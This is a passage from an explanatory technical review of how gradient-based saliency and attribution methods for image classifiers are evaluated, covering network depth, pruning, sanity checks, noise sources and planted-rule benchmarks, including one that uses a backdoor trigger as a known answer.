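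Grad-CAM on the pet photographs was an exception, with its score rising from 0.368 on ResNet-18 to 0.411 on ResNet-101. Pretraining made a larger difference than depth, as Grad-CAM scored 0.458 on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 0.373 on one trained from scratch. Pretraining did not help consistently elsewhere. It improved scores in 15 of 60 tests, lowered or failed to improve them in another 15, and made no significant difference in the other 30.

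Some of this flatness comes from the measures. On the pets dataset, the plain gradient beat a random ranking by only about 0.04, so its score had little room to fall on a deeper network. The second measure checks whether positive scores fall inside the region and negative scores outside it, and random scores give about 0.5. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP all averaged between 0.495 and 0.504 on every model and dataset. These results make up 27 of the 90 tests and could hardly have shown an effect of network size even if there was one.

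Extra depth also improved accuracy little on these tasks. ResNet-18 classified the pets nearly as accurately as ResNet-101, whereas on ImageNet, ResNet-152 was eight percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18. If a yes-or-no task does not need the extra layers, the deeper network may have learned much the same rule as the shallow one.

One of Cedro and Chlebus's checks did find a difference between small and large networks. They reset the weights in ten randomly chosen layers and measured how much each map changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no remaining correlation). For the plain gradient, the change was 0.79 on ResNet-18 and 0.89 on ResNet-101. They take this to mean that the maps of deeper networks depend more on what the network has learned. It could also mean that those maps are more fragile, since ten layers are a smaller part of a deeper network. The check used only 32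 images per seed, and the gap between the two DenseNets they compared was 0.01.

### How one score can fall while the other stays flat

The two studies don't contradict each other, because the single-deletion score compares a map with the network's behaviour, while a localisation score compares it with a region that people have marked.

For example, an image might have four patches, where A and B show a cat and C and D show the background. An explanation method ranks them A, B, C, D for both a shallow and a deep network. Deleting the patches one at a time confirms this order for the shallow network, so the single-deletion score is 1. For the deep network, the deletions give the order B, A, D, C, so every patch is off by one rank and the score falls to 0.6. The localisation score is perfect for both networks, because the two highest-ranked patches show the cat.

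A localisation score therefore can't detect errors in how the map ranks pixels within the marked region or within the background. It also can't detect a change in what the network uses unless attribution shifts between the two.

A map can also get a poor localisation score despite being right about the network, when the network relies on something outside the marked region. Alber looked for such cases by comparing how much of each map fell inside and outside the box around the object, for every ImageNet class on VGG-16. "Basketball" had the lowest share inside the box. In the examples shown, the maps highlighted the sports scene instead of the ball, and when a ball appeared without a sports scene, the network classified it as a ping-pong ball. The maps were therefore probably right about the network, even though they would score poorly on localisation.

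Something similar may have happened with the pneumothorax X-rays. The networks classified these reasonably well, but their maps were barely better than random at finding the marked tissue. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on other features of the image, such as artefacts. If so, a low localisation score reflects a fault in the network and doesn't show whether the explanation method works.

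*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, a broader 2022 benchmark of attribution metrics, supports this. It found that different metrics seem to measure different properties of a map, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another. The single-deletion result is therefore more relevant to the question of depth, since advocates of deep test networks are worried about faithfulness. The localisation results are mainly evidence against the opposite hope, that larger networks will produce maps that agree better with people.

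### Explaining fewer layers of the same network

Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 changes the training, the accuracy and the learned features along with the depth. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, offer a comparison that keeps the trained network fixed. They split it into two parts:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

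The first part, f_pre, counts as preprocessing, and the method explains only the second. If the split comes at the input, the method explains the whole network. If it comes after the last convolutional layer, the method explains only the few operations that turn the final feature maps into class scores, as Grad-CAM normally does. Moving the split changes the depth of the function being explained without changing the network's weights.

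To score the maps, Rao and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for one class fell on its photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

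The plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did poorly at the input of VGG-19 and ResNet-152, where their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. On all seven networks, from VGG-11 and ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, these two methods improved steadily as they were applied closer to the output. Grad-CAM did badly everywhere except near the last layer. It is usually applied there, so its usual advantage over the other gradient-based methods comes largely from having much less of the network to explain.

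*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports a similar pattern for faithfulness. It compares four methods at different layers using insertion and deletion tests. In six of the eight cases, a hidden layer gave a better result than the input.

Moving the split also changes what the map describes, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that depth harms gradient-based explanations. Later layers respond to larger and more meaningful parts of the image, and their maps are coarser, which hides fine noise. Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level maps to test the role of noise. On VGG-19, blurred Integrated Gradients maps outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explained the entire network. The gradient at the input evidently still contained information about which photograph mattered, mixed with noise that cancels out over a wide area. The blurring filter spanned 257 pixels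 of a 448-pixel grid, so it could help to identify the right photograph but not the right part of an animal.

Blurring improved Gradient×Input on VGG-19, but not on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation or on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues explain that batch normalisation centres the values entering the next layer around zero, which makes their signs more or less random. Whether a contribution counts for or against the class then depends heavily on the biases, which Gradient×Input leaves out. This agrees with the higher single-deletion scores that Hesse and colleagues found after removing batch normalisation and biases.

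Explaining fewer layers can also make a map less faithful. In another test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections so that only one photograph in the grid could affect the class score, and put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. The correct attribution for the disconnected photograph is therefore zero. The gradient-based methods gave it almost none, even at the input, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is zero. The plain gradient passed this test through the full depth of ResNet-152. Grad-CAM at the last layer had done well at finding objects, but it failed this test by highlighting both photographs, because it averages the gradient over all positions before weighting the feature maps.

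### Removing weights from one network

Pruning reduces a network's capacity without changing its number of layers. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) started with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They removed the weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from before training, and retrained the network. By repeating this, they removed up to 70% of the weights. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% throughout, so the comparison is largely free of the accuracy differences that usually exist between larger and smaller networks.

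They measured faithfulness with the ROAD deletion test. Pruning generally helped the two methods they tested, but by different amounts. The plain gradient improved with light pruning, was best with about 20% of the weights removed, and stayed above its original level after that. Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to 20%, began to improve beyond 30%, and was best at 50% to 70%.

These results support the view that spare capacity makes a network harder to explain, even when it adds nothing to accuracy. However, more pruning did not always help, since the plain gradient did best with most of the network's weights still in place. The maps' appearance also did not match their ROAD scores. Maps from both methods looked sharper up to about 30% pruning, but background noise returned at 50% and above, where Integrated Gradients scored best.

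Suwal and colleagues also examined what the network had learned about parachutes by grouping its internal activations into visual concepts. In the full network, the main concepts, such as a bright canopy against a clear sky, were easy to recognise. At 70% pruning, most of them mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and text. Heavy pruning can therefore make a network's gradients more faithful but its internal features harder for people to understand.

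The study covers one small architecture and ten classes. The pruned networks were retrained from their starting weights, so pruning may have changed which features they used as well as their capacity. Pruning ResNet-18 also can't show what happens at 152 layers, where the single-deletion scores were lowest.

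## Is a noisy explanation the method's fault or the network's?

Low scores on deep networks strengthen the case for complex test networks only if the explanation methods cause those scores. A speckled map might be accurate, because if a network reacts strongly to scattered pixels, a faithful map must be speckled.

This can happen even in a linear network. Suppose a network scores a row of four pixels as

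f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

The gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), which appears on a heatmap as alternating red and blue. This pattern is exactly right because the network detects fine stripes, but a viewer could easily mistake it for noise. Averaging the scores of neighbouring pixels removes the pattern but gives zero everywhere, which wrongly suggests that the network ignores the image.

### High frequencies in ReLU networks

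In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that something similar happens in trained image classifiers. They describe a map by its spatial frequencies. Broad patches of colour have low frequencies, and changes from one pixel to the next have high ones. Their summary measure is the expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A grainier map has a higher expected frequency.

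The network also has frequencies, which describe how abruptly its output changes as pixel values change. In a ReLU network, the sharp bends where units switch on or off add high frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that for images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the high-frequency end of the gradient map's spectrum follows the network's. The proof relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks, so they also tested its prediction on ordinary networks.

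As a control, they replaced ReLU with a smoothed version called SoftPlus:

φ(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

The parameter β sets how sharply the function bends. With β = 0.9, the slope rises gradually, from 0.29 at x = −1 to 0.71 at x = 1. With β = 10, the slope is practically 0 at x = −1 and practically 1 at x = 1, so the function is almost a ReLU.

They trained convolutional networks of three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in β and their random starting weights. They stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy between 60% and 80% so that the networks performed about equally well. On every dataset, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose with β. The explanation method stayed the same, so the extra graininess must have come from the networks.

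The high frequencies also seem to help the networks somewhat. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the accuracy limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy. Part of this gap may be due to initialisation, since there are well-established ways to initialise ReLU networks but not their smoothed versions.

Depth had little effect on the spectrum in these small networks. Batch normalisation increased the high frequencies considerably, which fits Hesse and colleagues' finding that removing it improves attribution scores. In a vision transformer, the version with ReLU had a slightly lower expected frequency than the one with the smooth function GELU (0.239 versus 0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

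### The explanation gap

Many explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, implicitly replace the network f with a smoother surrogate f̃. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

In the stripe detector, a surrogate with zero gradient differs from the network by 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4 at every input.

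For most methods, nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap as the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient. The table gives the expected frequency of each map, with the estimated gap in brackets; only the relative sizes of these numbers matter. The two small networks were trained on ImageNette and the other two on ImageNet.

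| Method | Small ReLU network | Small smoothed network (β = 0.9) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

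On the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad made the map less grainy but introduced a large gap. Training with the smoothed activation gave an even less grainy map with no gap, because the plain gradient describes the smoothed network. However, that map does not explain an existing ReLU classifier.

If the noise is faithful to the network, SmoothGrad produces cleaner maps partly by discarding information, and a test that scores clean maps higher will favour methods that describe a function other than the network's. SmoothGrad also changed the explanation most on the small network, where it lowered the expected frequency by 27%, compared with 6% on ResNet-50, although the two networks differ in much more than depth.

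The gap can't show that the plain gradient is faithful, because the plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. The estimate also compares only frequencies. Shifting a map sideways leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so a method could highlight the wrong part of the image and still have an estimated gap of zero.

### Noise from pooling layers

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same high frequencies. They trace much of the noise to max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position of that value, so a two-by-two window that receives a gradient of 1 passes back (1, 0, 0, 0), whereas average pooling would pass back (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Across a whole image, max-pooling produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

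In a ResNet-50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so this noise can't all reflect what a network has learned about images. Networks with average pooling had clearly less of this noise.

Muzellec and colleagues therefore filter the high frequencies out of the gradient. On 1,280 ImageNet images, they scored each map by its insertion result minus its deletion result, where higher is better. Filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. They had chosen the filter's strength to maximise this score, though on different images.

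A second measure, based on deleting random sets of pixels, hardly changed (0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues consider this measure biased towards grainy maps. But the blurred maps of Song and colleagues suggest that deletion tests may have the opposite bias.

They also checked how well the filtered gradient predicts the change in output when the image changes slightly. Its error was close to the full gradient's. How much this proves depends on which changes they tried. For example, if the stripe detector's four pixels all brighten equally, its output stays the same, and a gradient of zero predicts this as well as the correct gradient does.

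Max-pooling is also part of the network, so the noise it causes accurately describes how the network responds to tiny changes. If x₁ is the largest value, a tiny change to any other value doesn't affect max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), so the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) is correct. It misleads only users who want to know about larger changes, which could make another value the maximum. Filtering out the noise makes sense for those users.

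### Feature leakage

A gradient map can also highlight a whole region that is irrelevant to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A negative result means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

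The result was positive for a network with two hidden layers on SVHN, a set of house number photos. On Fashion-MNIST, the results for the same kind of network were no better than those for a random ranking at most levels. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever the new networks saw less than 40% of the pixels.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the test on networks with adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered slightly to cause mistakes and learns to resist such changes. The results were positive on all four datasets.

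The test relies on retraining, so it shares many of ROAR's weaknesses. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, in which the useful region is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern with no information. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. In a second version, where the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

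Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. A simplified version of their task has ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and all the rest are 0. This function classifies every example correctly:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If x₂ = 1, only x₂ contributes to the output, but the gradient is 1 for all five inputs. Because the function is linear, its gradient is the same for every example. A network with a hidden layer could have a different gradient for each example, but Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can persist in such networks. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal could appear. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved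 the same way, while an adversarially trained one highlighted only the input that carried the signal.

"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" attributes the problem to standard training, because changing the training fixed it without changing the explanation method. But the gradient in the simplified task is also correct, since a small signal at any of the five positions would change the output equally. The mistake is reading a large gradient as a contribution to the current prediction. Gradient×Input measures that contribution here, returning 1 for x₂ and 0 for everything else. On BlockMNIST, multiplying by the input might not help as much, because the uninformative pattern isn't blank.

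### Gradients that point away from the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, offer another reason correct gradients can look meaningless. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrangements, and many researchers think they lie close to a curved surface of fairly low dimension, called the data manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain realistic. Bordt and colleagues propose that the more of an attribution map lies in this space, the more meaningful the map is.

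For example, suppose every realistic image has two identical pixels, x₁ = x₂. The functions f = x₁ and f = 2x₁ − x₂ then give the same output for every realistic image, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (2, −1). Realistic images vary only along the direction (1, 1). The component of the gradient in that direction is 71% of the gradient's length for the first function, but only 32% for the second. Training on realistic images alone gives no reason to prefer either function, although the second function's gradient mostly reflects changes that would make the image unrealistic.

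To measure this fraction on images, Bordt and colleagues generated handwritten digits from ten numbers each, so that they knew the tangent space exactly. A random map of these 1,024-pixel images would have a fraction of about 0.1. The results for a network with four layers of weights and over 99% accuracy were:

- 0.31 for the plain gradient
- 0.40 for Gradient×Input
- 0.68 for the plain gradient after adversarial training

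The network is partly responsible for a noisy explanation. Bordt and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the fraction of the gradient that lies in the data's tangent space on every dataset where they tried it. High accuracy does not guarantee a large fraction. They constructed a task on which a classifier makes no errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the tangent space for almost half the inputs. During ordinary training, the fraction rose quickly at first, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

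The choice of method matters too. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all had higher fractions than the plain gradient on all six datasets. People also preferred the better-aligned maps. When asked which map better highlighted the object in 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10 images, participants chose Gradient×Input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times.

That is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Bordt and colleagues say that a map with no meaningful relation to the data is not an explanation, even if the features it highlights strongly affect the model. Someone who wants to know what the network computes would disagree, because the gradient of f = 2x₁ − x₂ is (2, −1) whatever the data look like. Bordt and colleagues also accept that alignment can't be the only requirement, since a random direction in the tangent space looks structured but contains no information about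 the model.

### Plausible maps from untrained networks

A clean map can also mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. If the map hardly changes in either case, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

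The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients at each ReLU, failed the weight check because its maps did not change when every weight was random. The results for Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. In an Inception v3 classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately.

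The outline remains partly because these methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is. The architecture can also produce outlines by itself. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides a single three-by-three filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the map looks like the output of an edge detector even when the weights are random. Their earlier short paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), conjectured that the lower layers of deep networks have a similar effect.

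If the map stays the same when the network changes completely, the cause may be the method or the choice of task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task can make a good method appear to fail. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and an untrained network's map might reasonably highlight it too.

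They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's. In the first, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In the second task, a ResNet-18 received two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

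Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye. Their examples show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model, but not that it does so reliably. They conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise that helps a method pass

Noisy maps have an unfair advantage in randomization-based sanity checks. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between two maps. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that returned new noise each time would get close to the best possible score. The shattered gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could help the plain gradient pass.

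Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no change to the upper layers can make that pixel matter. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much information past a randomised layer that the class scores before and after were still correlated. In their occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient.

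*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces a smoothed version of the weight check to deal with shattering noise. This version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image, then compares the averaged maps. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards so that intact lower layers can't preserve the map. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient-based methods score worse, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed.

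Noise had therefore helped the gradient-based methods only a little. Averaging reduced the largest difference in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The smoothed check turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad by averaging it over noisy copies of the input, so it no longer evaluates the original method. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noise may be a real property of a method and that removing it could bias the result. If the noise accurately reflects the network's behavior, the check removes part of the explanation.

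Their second version measures how much the entropy, or disorder, of a map's scores rises when all the weights become random. It does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset, which ranged from a small digit classifier to ResNet-18.

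### What a low score on a complex network establishes

A low score shows that a map failed a particular test on a particular network, which is a good reason not to use the map for the task that the test represents. For example, if a map ranks image patches differently from the deletion test, a user shouldn't rely on it to predict which patch would matter most if deleted.

The score doesn't show that the method misdescribed the network. Suppose the stripe detector adds up its responses to two four-pixel patches, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Deleting the striped patch lowers the output by 2, and deleting the uniform patch leaves it unchanged. The signed gradient adds up to zero in both patches, so it can't rank them, even though every entry is correct. Gradient×Input adds up to 2 and 0, which matches the deletions. The gradient fails the test because it measures how sensitive the output is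 to small changes in each pixel, while the test measures the effect of deleting a whole patch.

To find the cause of a low score, a tester has to change one thing at a time. If the same method gives a better map after the tester changes the network's activation function or training, the original network caused at least part of the problem. If the map stays the same when the network's behaviour changes completely, the problem lies with the method.

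A low score on a deep network does not mean that depth caused it, either. Feature leakage occurs with one hidden layer, poor alignment with the data occurs in a four-layer digit classifier, and a gradient can be correct but look noisy even with no hidden layers. A tester who finds a bad map on ResNet-152 should therefore look for the same failure on a smaller network before attributing it to depth.

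## Does the size of the network matter, or the difficulty of its rule?

The size of a network does not determine how difficult its rule is, so the lower attribution scores of deep networks could come from their size or from the difficulty of the rule they have learned.

Researchers can separate the effects of network size and rule difficulty with a planted rule. They generate training data in which one rule determines the label, train a network on the data, and check that the network follows the rule. They then know which parts of each image a correct map should highlight. They can also change either the rule or the architecture while keeping the other fixed.

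### Seven rules for the same images

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF from images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image can contain three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter has three possible states, counting its absence, and each box has two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image. The procedure is:

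1. Choose a rule, such as "the label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise".
2. Generate thousands of images of each kind and label them by the rule.
3. Train a convolutional network on all of them.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images of each kind separately.
5. Work out from the rule which objects a map should highlight and which it should avoid.

The second step forces the network to learn the rule, because a network that relied on the letter, or on only one of the boxes, would get some kinds of image wrong. Kim and colleagues used seven rules. They call a rule simple if it depends on one object and complex if it depends on several.

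| Setting | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple-FR | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides |
| Complex-CR2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: the letter decides |
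| Complex-CR3 | With the small box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex-CR4 | With the large box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

Where a rule gives no label, as when Simple-NR meets an image without a letter, they left out that kind of image.

They tested 11 explanation methods, or 15 counting variants of LRP and DeepLIFT, and scored the maps in two ways. The overlap score compares the n pixels in the relevant objects with the map's top n pixels, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. For a box of 100 pixels, a map with 67 of its top 100 pixels inside the box scores 67/133, or about 0.50, which is the threshold for success. The other score is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on relevant objects, also with a threshold of 0.5.

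The attribution share reveals errors that the overlap score misses. In an example from the paper, every pixel of the relevant object scores 1, every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8, and the background scores almost 0. The overlap score is perfect because the relevant pixels all rank highest, but 24% of the attribution is on the wrong object.

### Harder rules lower the scores

With the two simple rules, most methods put more than half of their attribution on the relevant object, on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and a related method called DeConvNet. Even with these rules, the relevant object's share fell when the image contained more irrelevant objects.

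With the five complex rules, the average share fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5, and no method reached 0.5 on the overlap score. The worst cases were much worse than with the simple rules. For example, an image under Complex-CR2 might contain the large box and the letter B but no small box. The label is 0 because the large box appears without the small one, so the letter is irrelevant and a map should highlight only the large box. Most methods gave more attribution to the letter. Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on this kind of image, all scoring below 0.5.

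The network changes along with the rules in this comparison. Kim and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers for the simple rules and a wider one with four for the complex rules, because networks with as few parameters as the first could not learn the complex rules almost perfectly. The lower scores could therefore still be due to the network's size.

They then repeated the experiments on AlexNet, which has eight layers, and VGG16, which has sixteen. On both networks, every method they tested had lower average and worst-case overlap scores for the complex rules. Capacity can't explain this drop, because each network kept the same architecture for every rule.

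Two further changes did not remove the drop in scores from simple to complex rules. Adversarial training, which had made gradient maps cleaner in experiments by Shah and colleagues, helped the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with simple rules, but scores still fell with complex ones. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered scores overall, and they were still lower with complex rules.

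Part of the drop may come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. Complex-CR2 can be written as

f = b₁b₂ + (1 − b₁)t

where b₁ and b₂ are 1 if the large and small boxes are present, and t is 1 if the letter is B. In the difficult image, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and t = 1, so f = 0. Removing the letter changes nothing, and removing the large box raises the output to 1, which agrees with the benchmark's answer. But Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns −½ for the large box and ½ for the letter, because the letter would have raised the output if the box had not cancelled it. Even when applied to the exact rule, the method puts only half of its attribution, in magnitude, on the object that the benchmark counts as correct. A rule that depends on a single object leaves no such room for disagreement.

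### Changing the rule and the network together

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, varied both factors. Their images contain two shapes from the game Tetris, a T and an L, on a noisy background of 64 by 64 pixels. There are four classification problems:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right. The shape is added to the background.
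- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background.
- **Moving shapes:** each image has a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** each image has both shapes, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two signs match.

In the XOR problem, each shape is positive in half the images of each class. No single pixel predicts the class, so a linear model can't solve the problem.

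They combined each problem with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise in which nearby pixels are correlated, and ImageNet photographs. The correlated noise turns some background pixels into suppressor variables. They trained a linear model, for the linear problem only, and two networks, one with four fully connected layers and one with four convolutional layers. They then tested 16 explanation methods, mainly by measuring the share of attribution that fell on the shapes and how far the attribution would have to move to match them.

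On the linear problem, most methods scored about the same on all three architectures. On the other problems, no architecture was consistently better. The convolutional network produced the best maps for moving shapes, while the fully connected network did relatively better when the shapes stayed in place. Clark and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers suit patterns that move and fully connected layers suit patterns in fixed positions.

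Correlated background noise had a more consistent effect, lowering the scores in most cases. With this noise, an edge-detection filter that ignores the network scored higher than nearly all the explanation methods on the moving shapes and XOR problems.

The problem therefore affects the scores more predictably than the architecture does, and it determines which architecture performs best. Clark and colleagues show the scores as box plots and do not calculate how much of the variation each factor explains, so we can't quantify the difference.

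On a smaller version of the benchmark, with images of 8 by 8 pixels, explanation scores fell from the linear model to the fully connected network to the convolutional one, except on moving shapes. This seems to support the view that complex networks are harder to explain, but the convolutional network's lower scores can't be the result of having more parameters, because it was much smaller than the fully connected network. Its four convolutional layers have 224 weights and biases in total, while the 32-unit layer of the fully connected network alone has 2,080. The convolutional network was also less accurate in seven of the eight combinations of problem and background, so its scores may be lower partly because it had learned the rule less well.

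Clark and colleagues also warn that networks can solve the same problem about equally well and still produce very different explanation maps. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly found that, for networks that model judgments of image authenticity, Grad-CAM maps agreed only moderately between architectures, and much less than within a single architecture. Deeper pretraining also led to better explanations on a benchmark of brain scans with artificial lesions, which Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe in *EXACT*.

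### A backdoor as a known answer

White boxes and Tetris shapes are far from the images that people usually want explained. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, planted a rule in residual networks trained on photographs. They used a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network return a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. Their test has five steps:

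1. Add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images, change the labels of those images to the target class, and retrain the network.
2. Run the network on a test image and on a copy with the trigger. It should classify the original normally and assign the copy to the target class.
3. Compute an attribution map that explains the target class for the copy.
4. Replace the copy's highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the original.
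5. Measure how much of the trigger the map found and how far the network's outputs have returned to normal.

For example, suppose the score for the target class is 2 on the original and 12 on the copy. If replacing the highlighted pixels lowers the copy's score to 4, then (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.2 of the trigger's effect remains. The replacement pixels come from the original photograph, so the test avoids the blank regions that cause problems in deletion tests.

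Yang and colleagues compared nine methods. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and several versions of Integrated Gradients generally found the trigger better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which both produce coarse maps. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier for the methods to find.

Yang and colleagues also planted the same trigger in residual networks of different depths. Unlike SMERF, which varied the rule, this experiment varied only the network. Most methods performed consistently across the networks, so depth mattered little to them when the rule was simple and fixed. The plain gradient, Grad-CAM and FullGrad were more sensitive to the choice of network, though Yang and colleagues do not report that these three methods got steadily worse with depth. The experiment did not test whether depth would matter more with a hard rule.

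Experimenters can give a language model a harder rule without changing its weights by writing the rule in its instructions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes 300 such test cases. The model has to classify a clinical note as immediate if the note mentions a code word, whatever the patient's symptoms. Harder versions require any one of two or three code words, or two code words together. Some notes also contain a decoy, such as "satin" when the code word is "velvet". The explanation method masks words and does not use gradients, but the same design could test gradient-based methods.

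### Did the network learn the rule?

A planted rule is useful only if the network has learned it. If the network relies on something else, a faithful map will get a low score. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained, for example, ignored the central objects.

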